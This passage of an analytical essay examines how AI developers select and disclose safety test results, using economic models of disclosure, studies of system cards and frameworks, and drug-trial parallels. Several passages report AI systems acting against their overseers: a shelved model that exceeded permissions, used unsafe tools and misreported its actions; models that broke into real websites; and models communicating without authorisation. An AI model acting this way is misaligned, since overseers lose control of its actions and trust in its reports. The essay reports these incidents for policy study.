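A regulator can sometimes learn more from a developer's best results than from results drawn at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a few randomly drawn results with the same number of top results from a larger batch, assuming the regulator knows the size of the batch and allows for the selection. Whether the regulator learns more from the top results depends on how the random errors are distributed.

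With normal (bell-shaped) errors, the best of ten scores is higher than a typical score but varies less, with a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single score. The regulator can subtract the expected boost and get a more precise measurement than one random score would give. The best score from an unlimited number of attempts would reveal the truth completely. With exponential errors, very high scores are more common, so the best of ten varies 1.24 times as much as a single score and the regulator learns less. Di Tillio and colleagues prove more generally that selection helps the regulator when very high errors are rare enough and harms the regulator when they are too common.

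In the earlier table, a pass from ten attempts was nearly worthless because a pass is the highest possible result on a pass/fail scale, and an unsafe model reaches it with enough attempts. On an open-ended scale, a safe model's best score tends to stay ahead of an unsafe model's, however many attempts each has. This is another reason for a regulator to ask for scores instead of pass/fail results.

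The effect on the regulator also depends on how the developer selects scores. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the regulator gains when the developer reports the best of a known number of scores, but loses when the developer reports only scores above some cut-off. The two practices could look much the same in a system card.

Di Tillio and colleagues mention a French examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. An AI regulator could copy this by having a developer run ten evaluations from an agreed list and present the best two. If reading results takes a lot of effort and the developer can produce hidden results easily enough, the regulator may do better by capping the number it will accept than by letting the developer end up disclosing everything. With pass/fail results, the same cap could leave the developer unable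 to persuade the regulator.

All this requires the regulator to know, or correctly infer, how many attempts the developer made and to have some idea of how the scores' errors are distributed. Nobody seems to have good estimates of that distribution for AI safety evaluations. A lucky choice of prompt can change a score a lot, which suggests that extreme scores may be too common for selection to help. Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so for those tests the regulator would need to know how often scores come out far too low.

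### How people read selected evidence

A developer can also select its evidence before testing, by choosing where to test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites Hunt Allcott's analysis of 111 trials of an American energy-saving programme. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and its effect was smaller at later sites. An AI developer might similarly learn from informal use that its safeguards work well in English and then run the formal evaluation in English.

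Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, ran a laboratory experiment on how people respond to this kind of selection. In their simplified version of the 2017 model, a treatment works at each of two sites with probability one half. A researcher tests it at one site, and an evaluator accepts it if the expected average effect across both sites is high enough.

If the researcher chooses a site blindly, a favourable result implies an average effect of 0.75 and an unfavourable one implies 0.25. A researcher who first learns privately whether the treatment works at one site can test there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't. The chance of a favourable result then rises from 50% to 75%, but such a result implies an average effect of only 0.67. An unfavourable result now proves that the treatment works at neither site.

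An evaluator with a low standard benefits from the selection, because an unfavourable result is now conclusive. An evaluator that requires 0.7 should accept a favourable result if the researcher chose the site blindly, but reject all favourable results if the researcher could select the site. When the researcher can select, they never win acceptance, and the evaluator misses treatments that work at both sites. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. Both sides would gain from a procedure that stopped the researcher from peeking before choosing.

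In the experiment, 18 pairs of people in Montreal played 30 rounds without selection and 30 with it. Those in the researcher's role behaved much as the theory predicts, choosing the site that favoured them 84% of the time. The evaluators did not follow the theory, which predicts that with a standard of 0.7 they would accept every favourable result when selection was impossible and none when it was possible. They accepted 51% and 46%, so they were too suspicious of honest evidence and too trusting of selected evidence. As a result, the researchers' overall acceptance rate at this standard rose from 29% to 34% when they could select, whereas the theory predicts a fall from 50% to zero.

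Degan and colleagues also had 18 evaluators play against computers that always selected in the predicted way, which removed any doubt about the other side's behaviour. These evaluators reacted more strongly, and their acceptance of favourable results at the 0.7 standard fell from 65% to 46% once selection was possible. Knowing how the other side selects seems to help, but they still accepted nearly half of the results they should have refused.

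The experiment was small, and the evaluators lost only a point or two out of 70 through their mistakes, so they had little reason to think harder. A regulator's staff would have more training and much more at stake, but they would also face a harder problem, because a system card doesn't reveal the selection rule or the number of hidden tests. If they marked down every card by the same modest amount, they would repeat the evaluators' mistake, refusing some honest developers whose evidence was good enough and approving some selective ones whose evidence was not.

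## What do AI developers report, and what do they leave out?

Since 2025, several research groups have listed what a good safety report should contain and counted what is missing from developers' reports. As outsiders, they cannot count the test results a company has withheld. They mostly studied documents that developers wrote for the public. Very few of these documents went to an official who could have blocked the release, so they show how developers report when their reputation and sales are at stake, and developers might report quite differently to an official with that power.

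### Three reports and a checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the closest reading of individual reports. It applied STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the checklist. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, all three settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

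Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, including 8 that were fully met. The reports met far fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

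The developers left out different things. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google's omission made a real difference to the reader. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

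The o3 report shows how much a test's format can affect its results. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The difference didn't show up in the easier format, perhaps because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this doesn't look like concealment. But a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

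None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests, fully described its elicitation, or clearly stated which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so a reader can't tell whether the questions required planning or just the recall of facts.

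Three reports are a small sample, and they are now old for this industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed. Google's 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon suggest that reports are at least no longer too short.

### Larger samples, cruder measures

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at far more results in much less depth. They gathered about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each score came with enough detail for an outsider to rerun the test. These details include the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied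 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers supplied none.

That zero is probably a little unfair. The data come from leaderboards and automatic converters, which may miss a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a system card. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability rather than danger. Even so, the study shows why a single score is weak evidence. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

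Reuel and colleagues found that independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for agentic ones, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. This is reassuring only for public benchmarks. The tests that matter most to a regulator, such as Anthropic's 33 questions, are often private, so outsiders can't repeat them.

Customers don't seem to press for safety documentation either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters of the cards had some safety-specific content, but often this was just a warning that the model might produce harmful text, with no account of any test. The amount of safety documentation depended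 on the developer, and a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Counting keywords, as the researchers did, is a crude measure, but the results don't support the hope that widely used models will come with better evidence.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

A developer's safety framework matters more now that California requires summaries of the assessments made under it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods can explain only part of the shortfall.

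The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague framework scores worse than one that ignores its detailed framework. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

Their most useful finding for a regulator is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A regulator can't check a result against a limit the developer hasn't stated. The companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause.

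More recently, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D−, and six of the nine companies got a D+ or below. The index covers much more than test reports, so the overall grades in this table are only a rough guide to what each company discloses.

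| Developer | Framework score (2025) | Safety index (July 2026) | Reporting on notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | System cards, plus regular risk reports with some redactions |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | Card for GPT-6 Astra on release day, amended six days later |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | No card when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025; 217 pages for Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 |
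| Meta | 21% | Fourth place, up from sixth | 27 private variants on a capability leaderboard in 2025 |
| xAI | 16% | F | No card when Grok 4 came out in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | No safety evaluation in the card for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Mistral | Promised but not published | F, last place | |

### Safeguards, elicitation and late reports

Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, which is the clearest published example of testing with safeguards on. In other reports, readers often can't tell whether the safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers did a poor job of drawing out its capabilities, or that the safeguards held and nobody tried hard to break them.

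Results from a test with safeguards on also apply only to users who face those safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Even an accurate test of the filters during those eleven months could have described the wrong situation for these users.

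Outsiders rarely catch weak elicitation, because they can prove it only by getting a better result themselves. Developers therefore reported most of the known cases themselves, as with the sabotage test of Claude Opus 4.6. Reed and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning in its o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. The warning is honest, but it doesn't help a regulator judge how much more the model can do.

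Developers publish some reports late and others not at all. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, breaking commitments it had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, Fortune reported. The version of the Gemini report that Reed and colleagues scored came out on 27 June 2025, about three months after the launch. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

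OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. According to the card's change log, OpenAI revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) six days later. It explained which evaluations it had built after training and added more about the limits of the work, including that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. A regulator that had to decide on the day of release would have done so without these additions, although the delay will have mattered little to most readers and a public change log is good practice.

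### Twenty-seven private variants

The best evidence of developers running many tests and publishing one comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by ability. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let some companies enter several versions of a model privately, look at the ratings and publish only the rating they preferred.

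In a sample of votes between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which tested all 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. These are minimum figures, because the sample can't have included every variant. Academic laboratories had none, which suggests that only some entrants knew private variants were allowed.

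A company can gain from this even if its variants are all equally good, because ratings vary by chance and it can publish the highest. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the top score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high on average. The simulations in the paper produce bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Gains that large would require variants that differ in quality. Picking the best of those is ordinary product development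 if the company then sells the variant it picked, which the Arena's rules didn't guarantee.

Arena users could have allowed for the selection if they had known how many variants there were, but they saw one rating and had no reason to suspect there were 26 others.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but the result from the two identical copies is persuasive regardless of who entered them. The study's implications for safety are less clear. McCaslin and colleagues say the practice might spread to safety evaluations, but don't cite a case where it has. Outsiders might not know if it had, because they found Meta's private variants only because the Arena was running the test, and developers run most safety evaluations themselves.

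### Moving the threshold

A developer can also respond to an unfavorable result by changing the standard used to judge it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues, who report this, also found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

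Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026 it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its risk report that month, Anthropic conceded that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that they didn't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks it reasonable to treat substitution as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare write strict ones, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

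In February 2026 a similar argument arose over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new law by not applying the safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may always have meant the framework this way, but outsiders can't check, because it published the clarification in the same report as the result it applied to.

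Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. With these promises, developers set the standard they then try to meet, whereas in the economic models the regulator sets it.

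### When developers publish bad news

Developers sometimes act on bad test results even when that means withholding a planned release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October. In tests it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

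A developer with an approval standard of 0 would have released it anyway, so OpenAI's standard is above 0, at least for some faults. But these faults also make the product worse, since few customers want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of concern for people other than its customers. When OpenAI realised that the model might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability, it slowed the release to add more safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then announced on release day that the model had reached that level, and gave only a small group of trusted testers the model's most powerful hacking abilities, although plenty of customers would have paid for them.

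The public knows very little about the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report didn't name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a developer that shelves a model has no release to write one for. The worst results may therefore be the least documented, even though a regulator assessing a retrained version would want to see them.

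Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is the fullest voluntary account of a developer's own failures. Anthropic's risk reports run to nearly 200 pages and appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report disclosed the missing filters. Anthropic had used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

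Anthropic also volunteered that its previous report, in February, had overlooked the contractor platforms, and it raised that report's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Separately, it raised its current estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, also from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

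The report has gaps of its own. It mentions a more capable model, used only inside the company, that hasn't been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before release, and it redacts one incident completely. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents review the draft. The review called the redacted incident one of the most informative about alignment and said Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic printed this criticism and called it fair, though a review by the company's own model is hardly independent. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic now has to disclose when it redacts something, so readers at least know that something is missing.

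Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst problems. Outsiders can't check that assumption, since a company with ten problems could appear frank by admitting only the six mildest. But it would be worse to judge developers by counting the failures they admit. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting would therefore rank Anthropic below companies that had admitted no failures, which would encourage developers to keep quiet.

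Developers sometimes leave out bad news because they don't know about it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three of those cases broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, an internal team at OpenAI saw models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but nobody passed on how serious it was. Both companies have since disclosed a good deal about such incidents, but a system card written before they found out would have been wrong, though written in good faith.

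### Strategy, security, haste or unsettled methods?

A regulator needs to know why a result is missing, because the reason changes what it should believe about safety. In the running example, the prior probability of safety is 0.9. A missing result leaves it unchanged if developers in a hurry lose results at random, but lowers it to 0.56 if they withhold only failures. If a fifth of all results go missing through haste and half of developers also hide their failures, the probability is about 0.82. This is barely enough for approval, and slightly more hiding would make it too low.

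Security explains only some of the gaps. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave two reasons for redactions, the risk of helping someone misuse a model and commercial sensitivity. Either could justify withholding questions about weapons or the best elicitation techniques, but not the temperature setting on an ordinary benchmark or the published scores of human experts. If security is the real reason, developers should be willing to show the full text to someone they trust. Anthropic has done this to some extent, for instance by showing the outside evaluator METR five passages it had redacted from its February report.

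Haste is a good explanation for late cards and for many small omissions. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions in a benchmark, are in the benchmark's own paper and would take a few minutes to add. If the cause is haste rather than strategy, developers should fill the gaps after the launch, as OpenAI did with some of its caveats on GPT-6 Astra, and their mistakes should make their models look worse about as often as better.

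Much of what every developer leaves out is probably missing because the field hasn't settled its methods. Nobody has agreed on how to describe elicitation, and the outsiders in the study by Reuel and colleagues also omitted most of the details needed to rerun a test. But unsettled methods can't explain why one developer reports something and another doesn't, and they don't fully explain why no developer reported what results would have changed its conclusion. The methods for this partly exist, since OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test. Developers have not stated publicly how the results would combine to change the overall verdict, and a company has an obvious reason not to commit itself in that way.

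Strategic selection fits the leaderboard case best, because the companies saw all the ratings and chose which to publish. It also fits the missing expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have made the model look more dangerous. But a single omission like this is weak evidence. If strategy explained many of the omissions, unfavourable results would be missing more often than favourable ones, and reports with unfavourable results would come out later. Researchers could test the second prediction by comparing how long each card took to appear with how favourable its results were.

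On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce a rule that developers publish a summary of their training data. Many summaries appeared as the date approached. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 and estimated that about 20 more models should have had one. These summaries cover training data, not safety tests, but their timing suggests that at least some developers could have published earlier and waited until they had to. The developers of the remaining models may have been running late, or may have doubted that they would be punished.

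Public documents may become less useful for this kind of research. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, developers increasingly give information to governments in private. This could help regulators but make it harder for anyone else to check the information.

The most direct way to test whether developers leave out results strategically would be to take a sample of released models, obtain the developer's complete record of evaluations for each, and compare the published results with the unpublished ones. If the unpublished results were no worse on average, haste and unsettled methods would be likelier explanations for the omissions. Consistently worse results would be strong evidence of strategy. The EU's AI Office could attempt this comparison because it can demand documentation, but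 it would miss any tests that were never recorded.

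## Would compulsory reporting of every test help?

When a developer tests in private, the regulator doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. It would know if developers had to report every test. In the original example, with a prior of 0.6, a trusting regulator lost 45 units per 100 models when the developer ran three tests and showed one pass. A regulator that saw all three results would approve only the models that passed every time. It would gain 39 units per 100 models, approving 44 safe models and one unsafe one.

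Compulsory reporting would also help honest developers. A suspicious regulator refuses any model with only one passing test. If the regulator could trust that it had seen every test result, it would accept a single pass as good evidence, and the chance of approval for a developer that tests once would rise from zero to 66%.

Both calculations assume that the developer tests as much as before. But a developer that must report every result can avoid bad ones by not looking for them, so the regulator may receive all the results but from very few tests.

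### Testing less when every result counts

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, works out when this objection holds. In her model, a product is already on the market, and the regulator decides at a deadline whether to withdraw it. The European Commission is in a similar position, since it can recall an AI model but can't delay its release. The developer tests for free and can stop at any time before the deadline. Testing may prove the product safe or unsafe at some random moment.

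Take a prior of 0.85, a regulator's standard of 0.8 and a deadline at time 1. Proof arrives at a rate of 1.5 if the model is safe and 0.5 if it is unsafe, so by the deadline testing has settled the matter for 78% of safe models and 39% of unsafe ones. Since safe models tend to yield proof sooner, a stretch of testing without proof is mildly bad news. After testing for a time *t* without proof, the odds that the model is safe are

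(0.85/0.15) × e^(−(1.5 − 0.5)*t*).

The probability of safety falls from 0.85 to 0.8 at *t* = 0.35, and to 0.68 by the deadline.

Suppose the regulator sees every result and a developer has a liability of 2, and so a standard of 0.5. At *t* = 0.35 the regulator is only just willing to leave the model on the market. If the developer stops testing there, the model stays, which is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units to the developer. If it continues, the regulator will withdraw the model unless the developer finds proof of safety in time, and the chance of that is only 0.5. The developer therefore stops and never learns what the remaining two thirds of the testing period would have shown. Unsafe models stay on the market in 12.6% of all cases.

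Under hidden testing, the same developer can safely keep testing until the deadline. If it finds proof of danger, it reports it, because it then wants the model withdrawn as much as the regulator does. Otherwise it says nothing. The regulator knows that a silent developer may be hiding weak evidence of danger, but 85 of every 94 silent developers have a safe model, a probability of 0.90, so it lets those models stay on the market. Unsafe models now stay on the market in 9.1% of cases. Both the developer and the regulator are better off than when the regulator saw every test result.

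The result reverses for a developer with a standard of 0.65, which loses more from an unsafe release. Stopping at *t* = 0.35 is worth only 0.43 units to this developer, so it keeps testing even in full view. The regulator then sees all the evidence there is and withdraws every model without proof of safety. The outcomes per 100 models are:

| Developer's standard | Testing | Safe models left on the market | Unsafe models left on the market | Developer's gain | Regulator's gain |
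|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Observable | 85 | 12.6 | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| 0.5 | Hidden | 85 | 9.1 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| 0.65 | Observable | 66 | 0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.65 | Hidden | 85 | 9.1 | 68.1 | 48.6 |

Compulsory reporting harms the regulator when the developer's standard is between 0 and 0.60, and helps when it is between 0.60, where the developer's behaviour changes, and 0.68. Above 0.68, the rule makes no difference because the developer and the regulator agree about every result that testing could produce. It also makes no difference at exactly 0, because such a developer won't test a product that the regulator would leave on the market anyway. The objection to compulsory reporting therefore applies only to a developer that cares somewhat about safety but much less than the regulator does. OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, may be such a developer, but nobody outside the company knows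 how high its standard is.

The effect of compulsory reporting depends just as much on the regulator's prior. With a prior of 0.75, which is below its standard, the regulator would withdraw an untested model, so the developer with a standard of 0.5 tests to the deadline even when the regulator sees the results. Hiding the results then only helps the developer keep bad models on sale, and compulsory reporting raises the regulator's gain from 14 units per 100 models to 58. With a prior of 0.6, the regulator would withdraw the model of any developer that reported nothing, so the rule changes nothing.

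(The figures for hidden testing assume that the regulator accepts silence whenever it reasonably can. Herresthal shows that there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator treats silence as bad news, and the results are then the same as under observable testing.)

### Does the model describe AI evaluations?

Herresthal's main model assumes that finding nothing is bad news, which looks wrong for AI. A team that searches for dangerous behaviour and finds none has mildly good news. Herresthal notes that if the belief in safety rises while nothing turns up, the developer always keeps testing and the regulator can't gain from hidden testing. In that case, the objection to compulsory reporting would fail.

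But that holds only if bad news is conclusive. AI evaluations often produce somewhat worrying results with several possible explanations, like the rise in some kinds of deceptive answer that OpenAI saw before it released GPT-5.5. Such a result could lead a regulator to block a model that the developer still wanted to release, and a developer that foresaw this would have a reason not to run the test. Herresthal also solves a version in which evidence builds up gradually in either direction, where hidden testing can again leave both sides better off.

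Her assumption that testing is free also favours the objection. The developer with a standard of 0.5 identifies 5.9 unsafe models per 100 over the whole period of private testing, and each one saves it 1 unit. If testing cost more than about 0.06 units per model, the developer wouldn't test to the deadline even in private, so the regulator would lose little by demanding every result.

A regulator could also look at the developer's records only some of the time. In the example, it does best with a 36% chance of seeing them, which is just low enough to keep the developer testing. Unsafe models left on the market fall to 5.9 per 100, and the regulator gains 54.8 units, more than under either full visibility or none. But the best percentage depends on the developer's standard, which the regulator doesn't know. For a developer with a standard of 0.3, it is 10%. Inspecting that developer 36% of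 the time would make it stop testing early, and the number of unsafe models would return to 12.6 per 100.

### Suspicion as a reason to test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will do, and customers decide whether to buy. A duty to disclose makes this knowledge less valuable to the company, because the company can no longer hide a bad result and no longer suffers for having no result. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a company that reports nothing of hiding something, but when it is mandatory, they know the company didn't look.

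The running example shows how much the regulator can gain from that suspicion. With a prior of 0.9, the regulator is willing to approve an untested model. Suppose that disclosure is voluntary, testing is cheap and the regulator expects every developer to test. It then treats silence as a failed test and refuses approval, so every developer does test. Of every 100 models, the regulator approves the 81 safe and 3 unsafe ones that pass, and gains 69 units. Under compulsory reporting, it knows that a developer with nothing to report has run no test, so it approves the model on the prior of 0.9. Developers who face no liability therefore don't test, and the regulator gains 50. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of voluntary disclosure, since there is another equilibrium in which nobody tests, the regulator doesn't find silence suspicious and it also gains 50.

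Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but say they found no simple way to describe when each is better. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. In their model, companies that learn more tell customers the good news, and customers then buy more of the safer products. This benefit is probably weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, because most of the possible victims aren't customers, and a company choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay more for one that won't help terrorists.

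Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent if companies must pay for all the harm they do, whatever care they took. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk. This doesn't solve an AI regulator's problem, since a developer can't pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. If companies are liable only for negligence, the choice between the two rules still matters, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing.

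### Enforcing the duty

A duty to report every test means little if the regulator can't discover the tests a developer leaves out. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a regulator that finds a product's faults with probability ρ and, when it does, also learns whether the company knew. A company with a bad result will disclose it only if

(1 − ρ) × π ≤ ρ × *F*

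where π is the profit it makes if it hides the result and escapes detection, and *F* is the fine. With a one in ten chance of detection, the fine must be at least nine times the profit. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would then deter a developer from hiding a result only if the release were worth less than about $111,000.

More inspection can require a larger fine. When inspectors look hard and find nothing, the public trusts the product more, so a company that escapes detection earns more by staying silent. In one example from Dahm and colleagues, the prior is 0.2 and profit rises with the cube of the public's confidence. The fine needed to make companies honest is then about 16% higher when inspectors find 80% of faults than when they find 50%.

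Stricter enforcement also reduces the reward for testing, and Dahm and colleagues construct a case in which tolerating some concealment is best. One enforcement policy covers two markets. With a fine of 990 and a detection rate of 34%, the first company tests and reports honestly, the second tests and hides its bad results, and total welfare is 1,227. Raising the fine to 1,000 and the detection rate to 36% stops the hiding, but the second company's customers then trust it enough to buy without evidence, so it stops testing and total welfare falls to 933. Dahm and colleagues chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and add that enforcement improved welfare in most of the examples they explored.

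A developer might also respond to a reporting duty by faking results. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, compares a researcher who can privately run any number of experiments with one who must register a single experiment in advance. He writes about academic journals but says the effects apply directly to drug approval. In his example, the researcher's claim is as likely to be true as false, and an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. Acceptance gives the researcher a payoff of 1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Each experiment reduces the payoff by 0.15, and faking a result reduces it by 0.75.

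Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments before giving up. The journal gains 1 from accepting a true claim and loses 1 from accepting a false one, for an average gain of 0.204. A single preregistered experiment, reported honestly, would raise that average to 0.3. But if that experiment fails, there is still a 20% chance that the claim is true, so the researcher's expected gain from acceptance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, slightly more than the loss from faking the result. The researcher therefore fakes it, the journal ends up accepting every claim, and its average gain falls to 0. A researcher with unlimited attempts stays honest because, after four failures, the claim is almost certainly false and the expected gain from acceptance is less than the loss from faking.

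In this example, raising the cost of faking only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, would make preregistration help the journal instead of ruining it. So a regulator that introduces preregistration should raise the penalty for manipulation at the same time. For AI, the more likely form of manipulation is a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities, which is easy to do, is hard to prove and may not break any rule.

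### What drug companies did

Antidepressant trials let us compare compulsory and voluntary reporting directly, because the same trials went through both. Companies seeking approval had to register their trials with the FDA and submit the data, but could choose which trials to publish in journals. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts that Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two records in 2008 and found 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished.

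Some of the published articles reported only selected analyses. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the benefit of each of the twelve drugs was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

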